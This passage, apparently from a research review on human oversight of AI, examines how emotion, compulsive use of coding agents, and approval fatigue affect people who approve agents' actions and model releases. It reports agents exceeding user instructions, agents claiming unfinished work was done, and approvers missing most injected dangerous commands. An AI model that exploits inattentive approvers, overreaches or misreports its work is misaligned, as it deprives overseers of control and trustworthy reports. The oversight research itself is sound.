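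Other small experiments have produced conflicting results. In *The effect of mood induction in a risky decision-making task* (1986), people in a good mood were the most willing to risk a hypothetical medical operation and people in a bad mood were the least willing, but the effects were significant only in the first and most personal of several scenarios. *Chasing emotional losses* reports that people took more risk when they felt bad, perhaps because they hoped a big win would cheer them up.

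### Large replications

*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) describes a much stronger test, with 7,000 online participants and a detailed analysis plan fixed in advance. Some participants watched film clips that made them calm, happy, sad, both afraid and anxious, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted. They and a control group that saw no clips then made risky choices with real money at stake. The clips strongly changed people's feelings but had no significant effect on their choices. People in positive moods took about as much risk as people in negative ones, and neither group differed from the control group.

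With so many participants, even a fairly small average effect should have been visible, so this result is better evidence than any of the small mood experiments, including Isen's, though those involved a different kind of choice. It also doesn't support the idea that an unrelated fear makes people cautious. Some of the 68 samples behind the correlation of 0.22 compared people who were already more anxious with people who were less anxious, and these groups may differ in other ways too.

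Appraisal theory has fared only slightly better. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 Americans. The experiments measured how prone people are to each emotion, rather than how they felt that day. The results supported the theory's predictions about general optimism and about positive and ambiguous events, but not its predictions about negative events or about which gambles people prefer. The failure on negative events matters most here because approvers judge possible harms.

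A good mood might still matter for certain people. *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making* pooled 51 studies (14,957 participants) of the tendency to act rashly when feeling strong emotions. People with more of this tendency made riskier choices, and it made no difference whether pleasant or unpleasant emotions triggered it. But the relationship was weak. The standardised coefficient was 0.086, so someone one standard deviation more impulsive than average would be expected to take less than a tenth of a standard deviation more risk. Masters and colleagues (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that incidental emotions affected choices only in men, and more strongly when the odds were unknown. The odds are also unknown for the risks of a new model, so this result deserves a larger test.

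### Anticipated reward and dopamine

Excitement involves expecting a reward as well as being in a pleasant mood. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, plays a large part in this expectation. Nerve cells release more of it when something turns out better than expected, or when a cue shows that a reward is coming. Dopamine has more to do with wanting a reward and working towards it than with enjoying it. An engineer is anticipating a reward in this sense when watching the last results come in from a test that is going well.

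Much of the research concerns the nucleus accumbens, the reward region that was more active when sleepless volunteers gambled. *The influence of insight on risky decision making and nucleus accumbens activation* describes an experiment by Knutson and colleagues (2008), in which people took more financial risk when anticipating reward cues unrelated to the gamble. Greater activity in the nucleus accumbens accounted for part of the effect. Brain scans alone cannot show that this activity causes risk-taking, but Nachev and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic risk control by human nucleus accumbens* by stimulating the region in a few psychiatric patients who had electrodes there as part of their treatment. The stimulation shifted the patients' choices towards risk. However, an electric current is a much cruder influence than good news, and the patients had severe illnesses that other treatments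 had not relieved.

Researchers have also tested this with L-DOPA, a Parkinson's medicine that the body turns into dopamine. Rutledge and colleagues (2015) gave it to healthy volunteers, who then gambled more often when they stood to win money but not when they stood to lose it. Sharot and colleagues (2012) found that when people on L-DOPA learned that a misfortune was more common than they had thought, they raised their estimates of their own risk by less than people who took a placebo. The second result is more worrying for oversight, because a safety reviewer's job is largely to revise estimates in response to bad news.

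Animal experiments suggest that dopamine's effect on risk-taking depends on the kind of risk. According to *Intersection of effort and risk*, amphetamine and some other drugs that increase dopamine signalling made rats more willing to press a lever for a large but uncertain reward. When the large reward came with a risk of an electric shock, amphetamine made them less willing. Isen's students also became more cautious when they themselves could be harmed.

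Sleep loss may also affect how people respond to reward. Gujar and colleagues (2011) showed people pictures that ranged from neutral to pleasant, and those who had missed a night's sleep rated more of them as pleasant. This may be compatible with the larger body of evidence that sleep loss lowers positive mood, because a picture rating measures a reaction rather than a mood. A person could feel flat in general and still overreact to something pleasant. A tired team might then respond too strongly to a good test result. The evidence for this is thin, though, since the larger 2023 study of sleep-deprived gamblers found a weaker brain response to wins.

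### Excited markets

The most direct experiment on excitement is about asset bubbles, in which people pay far more for something than it is worth. In *Bubbling with Excitement*, Andrade, Odean and Lin (2013) ran 48 markets with nine students in each. The students traded an asset that paid an average of 24 cents in each of 15 rounds and then became worthless. It was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after every round, and each trader's screen displayed the current value. Anyone who paid more than that could expect to profit only by selling at a higher price.

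Before trading, the students watched a clip of about five minutes, supposedly to pass the time. Students in half the markets saw an upbeat chase scene, and the rest saw a historical documentary, a horror scene or a sad scene from a drama. Prices rose above the asset's value in all four conditions, but the average bubble was 72% larger after the chase than after the documentary, 53% larger than after the horror scene and 44% larger than after the sad scene. Students rated the unpleasant clips about as emotionally intense as the chase, so intensity alone does not explain the difference. Among students who saw a chase, those who reported the strongest emotion earned the least.

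Andrade and colleagues then ran six more markets in which some students had watched the chase and others the documentary. After three rounds of trading, 98 students predicted the next two prices. They had all seen the same prices, but the excited ones were more likely to expect the rise to continue. A team that has watched its model's scores climb for months might make a similar mistake by assuming that its safeguards will keep working as the model improves.

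The published version of the experiment (2016) covers 55 markets and reports larger bubbles after exciting clips than after calm or frightening ones. Breaban and Noussair (2018), in *Emotional State and Market Behavior*, used software to read traders' faces in a similar market. Positive emotion was associated with buying and overpricing, and fear with selling and falling prices. Rising prices could also have put the traders in a good mood, so the face readings alone do not show which came first.

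These findings are hard to reconcile with the null result from 7,000 people. One possible explanation is that the large study made people happy, whereas the chase made them excited, a higher-arousal state. Another is that traders react to one another. If excitement makes each trader slightly more optimistic, their purchases raise the price, which makes the optimism seem justified. A small effect on individuals could grow this way, but would barely be detectable in an experiment where each person decides alone. The bubble experiment also had far fewer independent results than the large study, because each market counts as one result and only eight markets followed each of the three less exciting types of clip.

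### Gambling after a win

Success can change a person's position as well as their mood. Gamblers who are ahead often treat their winnings as the casino's money and bet them more freely, which economists call the house money effect. *An Experimental Examination of the House Money Effect in a Multi-Period Setting* (Ackert, Charupat and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea to Thaler and Johnson (1990), who found that people took more risk after a gain and could become more cautious after a loss.

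Established theory could equally predict that people take less risk after a win. *Closing a mental account* explains that in prospect theory, an influential account of risky choice, each extra dollar of gain matters less than the one before, so a person who is already ahead has less reason to gamble for more. The house money effect, the opposite pattern, depends on people counting a new loss as a smaller win instead of as a loss. For example, someone who wins $100 and then loses $30 thinks of themselves as $70 ahead.

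Ackert and colleagues ran nine sessions, each with eight business students. They gave each student $60 in some sessions and $75 in others, and the students then bid for shares that had an equal chance of paying $40 or nothing. The average opening price was $17.10 in the sessions with less money and $20.37 in those with more, so an extra $15 raised the price by about a fifth. In later rounds, the students won or lost money on their shares, but these changes in wealth had no consistent effect on prices.

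The house money effect seems more reliable for windfalls than for money that people have won by taking risks. AI companies' successes are more like winnings than windfalls, because a team works for months towards a good test result and takes a risk each time it releases a model. Thaler and Johnson's result is therefore a weak basis for predicting that a run of safe releases will make executives reckless, although such a run might do so for other reasons, such as persuading them that the danger was exaggerated.

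### Traders and judges

In a field study, Coates and Herbert (2008) took saliva samples from 17 male traders in London over eight working days. The traders tended to make more money on days when their morning testosterone was high. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose when their results and the market became more volatile. *The Bull of Wall Street* (2017) cites such field evidence that testosterone predicts how well professional traders perform.

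The study of traders did not show that success increases risk-taking through a hormonal feedback loop, although it is sometimes cited as evidence for this. It measured profit, which can rise because a trader takes more risk, concentrates better or has a lucky day. The researchers studied 17 men and did not control their hormones, so they could not tell whether testosterone had changed the trading or whether traders who already expected a good day had higher testosterone.

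Eren and Mocan, in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the state's leading college football team unexpectedly lost, but unexpected wins had no effect. The longer sentences came mainly from judges who had attended the team's university, and they affected mostly Black defendants.

This is some of the best evidence that an incidental emotion can influence an expert's serious decision, but it concerns disappointment. The absence of any effect after wins counts against the idea that elation works the same way. Some caution is also needed because reanalysis did not support the similar finding about sleepy judges. A longer sentence is also an ambiguous measure of risk-taking, because a judge who imposes one may be angry or may want to avoid the danger of releasing someone too early.

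### From film clips to a launch decision

No known study has tested whether excitement about an AI model changes people's willingness to release it. The experiments on incidental mood could underestimate the effect, because people can often discount a good mood if they realise it comes from something irrelevant, such as the weather. An approver who is excited about a model has no obvious reason to discount the feeling, since the model's performance is relevant to the decision.

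Framing experiments hint that feelings about a decision affect risk-taking differently from unrelated feelings. In these experiments, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with the options described as either gains or losses. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* summarises two of them. In one, people who felt good about their decision took more risk when the options were described as losses. In the other, people who saw pleasant but irrelevant pictures before each choice took less risk when the options were described as losses. The first result is only a correlation, and the good feeling may have come after the choice.

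The affect heuristic could be especially misleading with frontier models, because the result that excites the team may itself be evidence of danger. The heuristic works reasonably well when good things tend to be safe, but a model that finds a subtle flaw in a company's code can probably help an attacker find one too. An approver who lets enthusiasm about the model's ability lower their estimate of its risk would be moving the estimate in the wrong direction.

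High stakes might offer some protection if Isen was right that happy people become careful about serious losses. But her students stood to lose their own credit, whereas most of the harm from a bad release would fall on strangers. A delay would hurt the team itself. A happy team could therefore care most about not missing its launch date, and mood maintenance would then favour release.

Expertise might also help. Andrade and colleagues cite research in which markets with experienced traders had smaller bubbles or none, but they also cite a study in which experienced traders produced bubbles again after market conditions changed. Release decisions resemble the second case, because each new model differs from the last in ways that nobody yet fully understands. A good mood is not always a handicap for an expert. Isen (2001) argued that a mildly good mood can improve problem-solving and decisions,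 including medical ones, and a reviewer in a good mood may be more willing to work through a long report.

Groups could reduce the effect or make it worse. A frightened colleague may restrain an elated one, unless both have just celebrated the same result. The staff who built a model hear about its success together and discuss it, so their optimism could build as it did among the traders in the bubble experiments. A reviewer from outside the team would be less exposed to this optimism, but an impressive demonstration could still sway them.

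## Can using AI agents become compulsive, and does that impair judgement?

A programmer who works with a coding agent may have a small success every few minutes, and some programmers say they find it hard to stop. Use is compulsive when a person finds it hard to stop and continues despite harm to sleep, health or work. Compulsive use matters for oversight because the person who approves an agent's actions is usually the person using it. Many of the people who test and release frontier models use the same agents in their own work.

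### What heavy users report

The software developer Armin Ronacher gives one of the most detailed accounts in *Agent Psychosis* (2026). He recalls that he did not sleep when he first got hooked on Claude and spent two months prompting it excessively. He built many tools that he felt great about but hardly used. He also describes watching people run ten agents in parallel at three in the morning and hearing them say they had never been more productive.

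In April 2026, Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* collected similar statements. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December and spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to agents. He feels extremely nervous when part of his monthly allowance is left over, and rushes to use it up. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had stayed up for 19 hours and gone to bed at 5 a.m. Quentin Rousseau, the technology chief of a software company, could not sleep for months after he switched to agents, and eventually needed prescription medication. The developer and blogger Simon Willison saw elements of gambling and addiction in how people use the tools.

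These are self-reports by prominent enthusiasts who took up agents early and talk about them to large audiences. "Psychosis" is a figure of speech, since none of them describes losing touch with reality. Axios points out that programmers worked through the night to meet deadlines long before they had agents.

Less famous developers say much the same. In LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), Eren Celebi, a principal engineer at an advertising firm, says nobody tells him to work late, but he can't get himself to leave the computer. Doug Sims, a senior engineer at Paramount, says side projects take up his weekends, though he expects the problem to ease as the excitement fades. A third developer, Alon Sabi, goes to bed later than he used to but also takes more walks, because he can plan the next step away from the screen. Willison (2026) quotes Tom Dale, who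 had seen compulsive use of agents and "near-manic episodes" among the engineers he talked to. These accounts don't show how common the problem is, because journalists and bloggers have little reason to quote developers who stop work on time.

### The slot machine comparison

Rousseau and the veteran programmer Steve Yegge both compare coding agents to slot machines. The comparison rests on variable-ratio reinforcement, in which a reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts. Animals and people rewarded this way tend to respond quickly and steadily, and to keep going long after the rewards stop.

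A coding agent could have a similar effect. Typing a prompt takes a minute or less, but the user can't tell in advance how long the agent will work or how good the result will be. Often the result is mediocre, sometimes the agent fails badly, and now and then it produces in ten minutes what would have taken the user a week. Whatever the result, the user can improve it or try something new with one more quick prompt.

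Suppose one prompt in five, at random, gives an excellent result. Ten prompts in a row will then all disappoint about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and the next prompt will still have a 20% chance of success. The user therefore can't tell from past failures when to stop. If every fifth prompt succeeded instead, the user could take a break after each success, knowing that the next four results would be poor.

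The agent may not provide a stopping point either. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested five models on 60 codebases by repeatedly asking them to refactor the code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. All five kept editing when the code needed no further changes. Even after a model stopped, it often started again when asked again. Most of the edits were superficial and made the code longer without improving it. A user who waits for the agent to say the work is finished could stay up much longer than the work requires.

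Thomas (2026) adds two ideas from gambling research in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, an essay on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. In vibe coding, people generate large amounts of code that they often don't intend to read. The first idea is the loss disguised as a win. On a modern slot machine with many lines, a player can bet 20 cents, get 15 back, and hear a celebratory sound despite losing 5 cents. Thomas reports that players react physically to these losses much as they do to real wins.

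An agent's work could mislead a programmer in the same way. An agent might take five minutes to deliver a feature that would take an hour to write by hand. If checking and repairing it takes another 30 minutes, the programmer has saved 25 minutes, but if it takes 70, the programmer has lost 15. The programmer feels the excitement when the code arrives, and at that point both cases look the same.

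The second idea is dark flow. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used "flow" for complete absorption in a task that matches a person's skill and gives clear feedback on how well they are doing. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for a similar absorption without those conditions. Thomas argues that vibe coding fits the description of dark flow because its feedback is misleading, the match between challenge and skill is unclear, and users feel more in control than they are.

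Unlike gambling machines, agents often produce something useful. A casino sets its machines so that players lose on average, whereas a programmer may well gain from using agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload and 72% said they made coding more enjoyable. But disguised losses are evidently common too, since 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often saw plausible but incorrect results. Code that nobody keeps may still have been useful. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, notes that agents make it easy to write exploratory code that is very useful for a very short time. Some of Ronacher's unused tools may have been such experiments, though he does not describe them that way.

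A programmer can also improve the odds through skill, unlike a gambler at a slot machine. The programmer can give the agent better context, and a failed prompt often shows what to change in the next one, so a good programmer would learn something from the ten failures in the example above. An agent may also take many minutes to produce a result, while a slot machine pays within seconds, and delayed rewards usually reinforce behaviour less strongly. People who run ten agents at once shorten the wait, because one of them is nearly always about to finish.

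Rousseau says the tools are designed to be addictive, and Thomas says companies engineer both slot machines and language models to maximise a psychological reaction. She points out that companies train language models to give answers people like. Such training could make agents flattering and pleasant to use, but it doesn't show that anyone designed the timing of their successes to keep people using them. Agents could produce irregular rewards simply because they are powerful and unreliable. If so, the pattern should weaken as agents become more reliable, unless users respond by giving them harder tasks.

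The analogy explains why stopping might be difficult, but it doesn't establish whether a person would be better off stopping. Useful results don't rule out compulsion, since people can work or exercise compulsively. They may make compulsion harder to recognise, because the user always has a good reason to continue.

### Is it an addiction?

The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, lists gambling disorder and gaming disorder as disorders due to addictive behaviours. It has no equivalent for AI use, but its criteria for gaming disorder offer a useful comparison. A person with gaming disorder has impaired control over gaming, such as how long they play, and gives it increasing priority until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities. They also keep playing, or play more, despite negative consequences. The pattern must cause marked distress or significant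 impairment. It must normally last at least twelve months, but a clinician can diagnose the disorder sooner if the symptoms are severe and the person meets every other requirement.

The published accounts match only some of these criteria. Celebi's difficulty in leaving his computer suggests impaired control, but he doesn't report serious harm. Ronacher describes two months of excess, well short of a year. Rousseau suffered enough to see a doctor, but for insomnia, which is different from being unable to stop using agents. The criterion about priorities is also hard to apply to work. Gaming for sixteen hours a day would leave no time for a job, but giving instructions to agents is largely what Karpathy's job consists of.

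In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries and tried to separate addiction from two milder patterns, dependence and overreliance. They define dependence as using a tool routinely because it is useful, overreliance as trusting it beyond its abilities, and addiction as compulsive use with impaired control and negative consequences. A psychologist reviewed the questions they wrote for each pattern, but they did not statistically validate the questionnaire as a psychological scale.

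De Souza Santos and colleagues asked participants ten questions about addiction, and on most of them, more than half answered "often" or "very often". Many said they frequently spent longer with AI tools than they had intended, failed to carry out plans to rely on them less, and felt restless without them. Their descriptions of a day at work without the tools seem to contradict this. Forty-five mentioned slower or less efficient work, 35 said it would make little or no difference, and only a few mentioned any emotional reaction. The researchers therefore describe the participants' use as habitual rather than compulsive.

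Neither set of answers is conclusive. The first set looks implausibly high. A clear majority also said they frequently ignored colleagues or meetings and trusted AI to complete their work, so some participants may have chosen high numbers whatever the question. The second set might be too reassuring, because imagining one day without a tool is a poor test of whether a person can stop using it at midnight. Most participants came from a website that recruits people for research, and the researchers warn that the survey cannot show how common these behaviours are.

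Some researchers object to the addiction label. De Souza Santos and colleagues cite Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) to argue that repeated use alone does not show impaired control or a problem. A questionnaire adapted from research on gambling or gaming can easily miss this distinction, because thinking about gambling all day probably indicates a problem, whereas often thinking about how to use a new tool at work may just be part of being good at the job. The label could also lead an organisation to treat a workload or deadline problem as an illness in its staff.

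For oversight, a diagnosis matters less than whether an approver can stop when they mean to, whether they are losing sleep, and whether they can still judge the agent's work. A person could have all three problems for a month before a launch without having a disorder.

### Risky choice in gambling and gaming disorder

If heavy use of agents resembled a behavioural addiction, research on gamblers and gamers might indicate how it affects decisions. Meta-analyses find that people with gambling disorder make riskier and less profitable choices, on average, than comparison groups. Much of the evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks and gradually discover that two of them pay large wins but lose money overall. People with gambling disorder continue to draw from those two decks more often. Research on gaming disorder generally finds the same pattern,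 but less consistently.

These studies cannot show whether the disorder or the poor judgement came first. Most of them compare people who already have a disorder with people who don't, at a single point in time. Gambling might make people worse at judging risk, or people who judge risk badly might be more likely to develop a gambling problem. Impulsivity, depression or heavy drinking could also contribute to both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test people before the problem began and again as it developed.

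In the Iowa task, as in some of the sleep experiments, people who learn slowly from losses can also appear to like risk. Even if gambling does damage judgement, years of financial losses and secrecy are very different from a few months of late nights with a useful tool. This research gives little reason to expect that a programmer who overuses coding agents will accept more risk when approving a command or a model.

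### Feeling faster and working slower

The evidence is better on how well people judge the tools they use. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

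Before each task, the developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. After the trial, they estimated how much AI had helped. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. The table converts the answers into the time needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
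| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI slowed the developers down by 19%, yet they finished the trial believing it had made them 20% faster. They misjudged the tool's effect even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

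Thomas cites this result as a sign of dark flow, but the trial did not measure absorption, craving or loss of control. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using the code editor from the trial afterwards. Time may seem to pass faster when work is easier, or a person may sensibly accept slower work in return for less strain. The trial is therefore evidence about self-assessment rather than compulsion. It is also small, and METR (2026) gives a wide confidence interval for the slowdown, from 2% to 39%.

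The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 new ones in an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most were missing from the data. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

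This reluctance could be a sign that the tools are compulsive, but it could also mean that they are very good. Lower pay probably contributed too, since METR had cut the hourly rate from $150 to $50. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand, which seems more like a sensible choice than a compulsive one.

More recent evidence leaves little doubt that the tools help. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded in November that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The conclusion comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which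 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

It is less clear whether people have become better at judging their own gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR knew of no study other than the 2025 trial that had compared developers' estimates with measured results in the same group. The evidence for the 39-point gap between estimated and measured results therefore comes from only 16 people, who used tools that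 are now long outdated.

### Sleep, attachment and liking

Heavy use of agents could impair approvers' judgement if they lose sleep, become attached to their own output, or come to like the tool they have to judge. Each of these could happen without addiction, and each calls for a different response.

Lost sleep is the best-supported way that compulsive use of agents could impair judgement, because experiments have shown that it harms attention. It is unclear how much sleep people lose by using agents. 商傳媒's Chinese-language news report *八成開發者陷AI寫碼依賴困境 生產力迷思恐釀職場倦怠* (2026) covers a survey of 305 developers by the company Coddy Tech, in which 43% said they had continued coding after work when they meant to stop, and 32% said they had put off sleep. LeadDev cites a study of more than 500 developers by the analytics firm Multitudes, in which those who used AI tools submitted 19.6% more code outside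 their usual hours. These figures come from the companies themselves, and developers who submit code late may have taken time off earlier in the day.

Employers may also be responsible for some of the late nights. Half of the developers in the Coddy Tech survey said their employer expected more output because of AI tools. Sleeping five hours impairs an approver whether the cause is fascination or a deadline. But advice about self-control will do little for someone whose manager has set an impossible target.

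Attachment to one's own output could affect the judgement of even a well-rested approver. Ronacher maintains open-source projects, where strangers submit code for him to accept or reject. He finds that contributors who used AI carelessly often can't see what is wrong with their work and are upset when he rejects it. They felt good about it, and the agent had told them it was good. A person who approves an agent's commands is in a similar position, because each command advances a project they started and want to see finished.

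Psychologists have found that people value things more when they helped to make them, which is called the IKEA effect. The effect depends on how much effort people put in, and prompting takes little, so it might be weaker for an agent's code than for a self-assembled bookcase. But people might also count the hours they spent supervising the agent as effort. The main evidence for this kind of attachment to agents' code comes from Ronacher, a frustrated maintainer who sees the worst submissions. A colleague with no stake in the project could review the work without this bias, even if the author could not.

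Liking for the tool matters most in release decisions, because a company's staff may help assess a model they enjoy using every day. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI's contribution to AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence of the overall level of risk, for reasons including the small sample, the framing of the questions, and METR's own earlier finding that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

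Fondness for a model could make its users either more or less cautious about risk. If they overestimate how much it speeds up research, they will also overestimate how close it is to dangerous abilities, which should make a release decision more cautious. But they might also be less cautious because they excuse its mistakes or assume it will behave as well for strangers as it does for them. A survey only about productivity would miss this second bias.

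Knowing about the problem may help. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its 2026 survey. METR tentatively suggests that the staff remembered the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates towards the truth, although they may also have overcorrected or had work less suited to AI.

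## Does overseeing AI tire the overseer?

Heavy use of agents can deprive an approver of sleep, but checking the agents' work might also impair the judgement of someone who slept well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight degrades the overseer. Part of their argument concerns loss of skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who hand a task to a machine get out of practice, and so become less able to step in when it fails. This problem differs from being in poor condition, because a night's rest will not restore a lost skill.

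Scrutiny can also decline within hours. An approver may be mentally fatigued, or may have seen so many harmless requests that they no longer really look at them, which psychologists call habituation. The two look much alike from the outside, but a rest that restores a tired approver may do little for a habituated one.

### Watching for rare dangers

People who watch for occasional signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In typical laboratory tasks, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. According to a leading theory, sustained attention is hard work, even when the task looks easy, and gradually uses up a limited mental resource.

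Supervising automation is more varied than most laboratory tasks, and the decline may take longer to appear. In one simulation, 131 psychology students supervised four drones for two hours. In the harder of their two main tasks, software marked the enemy tanks in an image, and the student had to check that it had not confused them with similar-looking friendly ones. The software's recommendations were right 87% of the time for about half the students and 60% for the rest. With the less reliable software, accuracy stayed fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software, and students maintained their accuracy better on an easier counting task.

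The late recovery suggests that motivation matters too. The students could see on a map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a final effort. They felt much less engaged after the two hours than before, although they rated the workload as low, so an overseer can apparently tire without having much to do. Tired overseers do not necessarily accept more of the software's recommendations. In the tank task, students accepted fewer as time went on, even though the researchers had expected tired students to rely more on the software.

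The simulation most closely resembles watching an agent as it runs, which 57% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they did. A permission prompt is different because it stops the agent and alerts the approver. But approvers still face the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and others found that most of the effect came from people needing stronger evidence before reporting a tool, rather than from a reduced ability to tell whether one was there.

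An approver who isn't tired could still end up with a high threshold just by trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Take the approver from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 2. If half of all requests are dangerous, a stopping threshold of 1.0 leads to the fewest mistakes. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, the best threshold by that measure is about 3.3. An approver who used it would be wrong less than 1% of the time but would miss about 90% of the dangerous requests. For 1.0 to be the best threshold again, a miss would have to count as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Deleting a production database is probably at least that much worse than an unnecessary interruption, but approvers deal with interruptions every day and hardly ever see a disaster.

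### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, close to its earlier figure of 93%. Many users also set up Claude Code to show them fewer prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

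*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users wanted to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the script can contain anything, so even a fully alert approver would have trouble judging it.

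The most direct test of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

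The decline in refusals looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue would explain only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If everyone had refused as often as the early group, the overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6% to 17%.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered more than fifty prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which could have made them less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative.

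Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether they had become worse at recognising danger or less willing to object. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early in the session, the same as the general refusal rate among Claude Code users. Their sensitivity would then have been about 0.9. If they still refused 3% late in the session, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 0.2. If they refused only 0.5% by then, their sensitivity would have stayed the same, but their threshold for refusing would have risen.

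Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also found poor scrutiny in people who had no time to get tired. In one group, 34 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. They had to allow or refuse each of its 18 actions, and they allowed 40% of the seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. The rarity of overreach cannot explain the result either, because more than a third of the actions were overreach.

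Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In a second group, software allowed eight actions automatically and prompted people about the other ten, and they allowed 46% of the overreach. A third group set their own rules in advance and saw an average of about 11 prompts, but allowed 67% of the overreach they were asked about. The comparison with the third group is less reliable, because their own rules determined which prompts they saw and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to that group.

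Some of the approvals were probably sensible. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people let an agent exceed its instructions, not how often they miss a danger.

### Habit, trust or choice

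Reviewers of agents' code also become more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. Between the first and second half of each reviewer's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last.

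Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' submissions did not get smaller, so easier reviews are an unlikely explanation. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the evidence best, partly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and all four agents they focused on received updates in 2025. If the code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

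Mental fatigue alone is unlikely to explain the trend, because the reviewers had many nights to recover. Giving approvers more breaks might therefore do little to change a trend like this.

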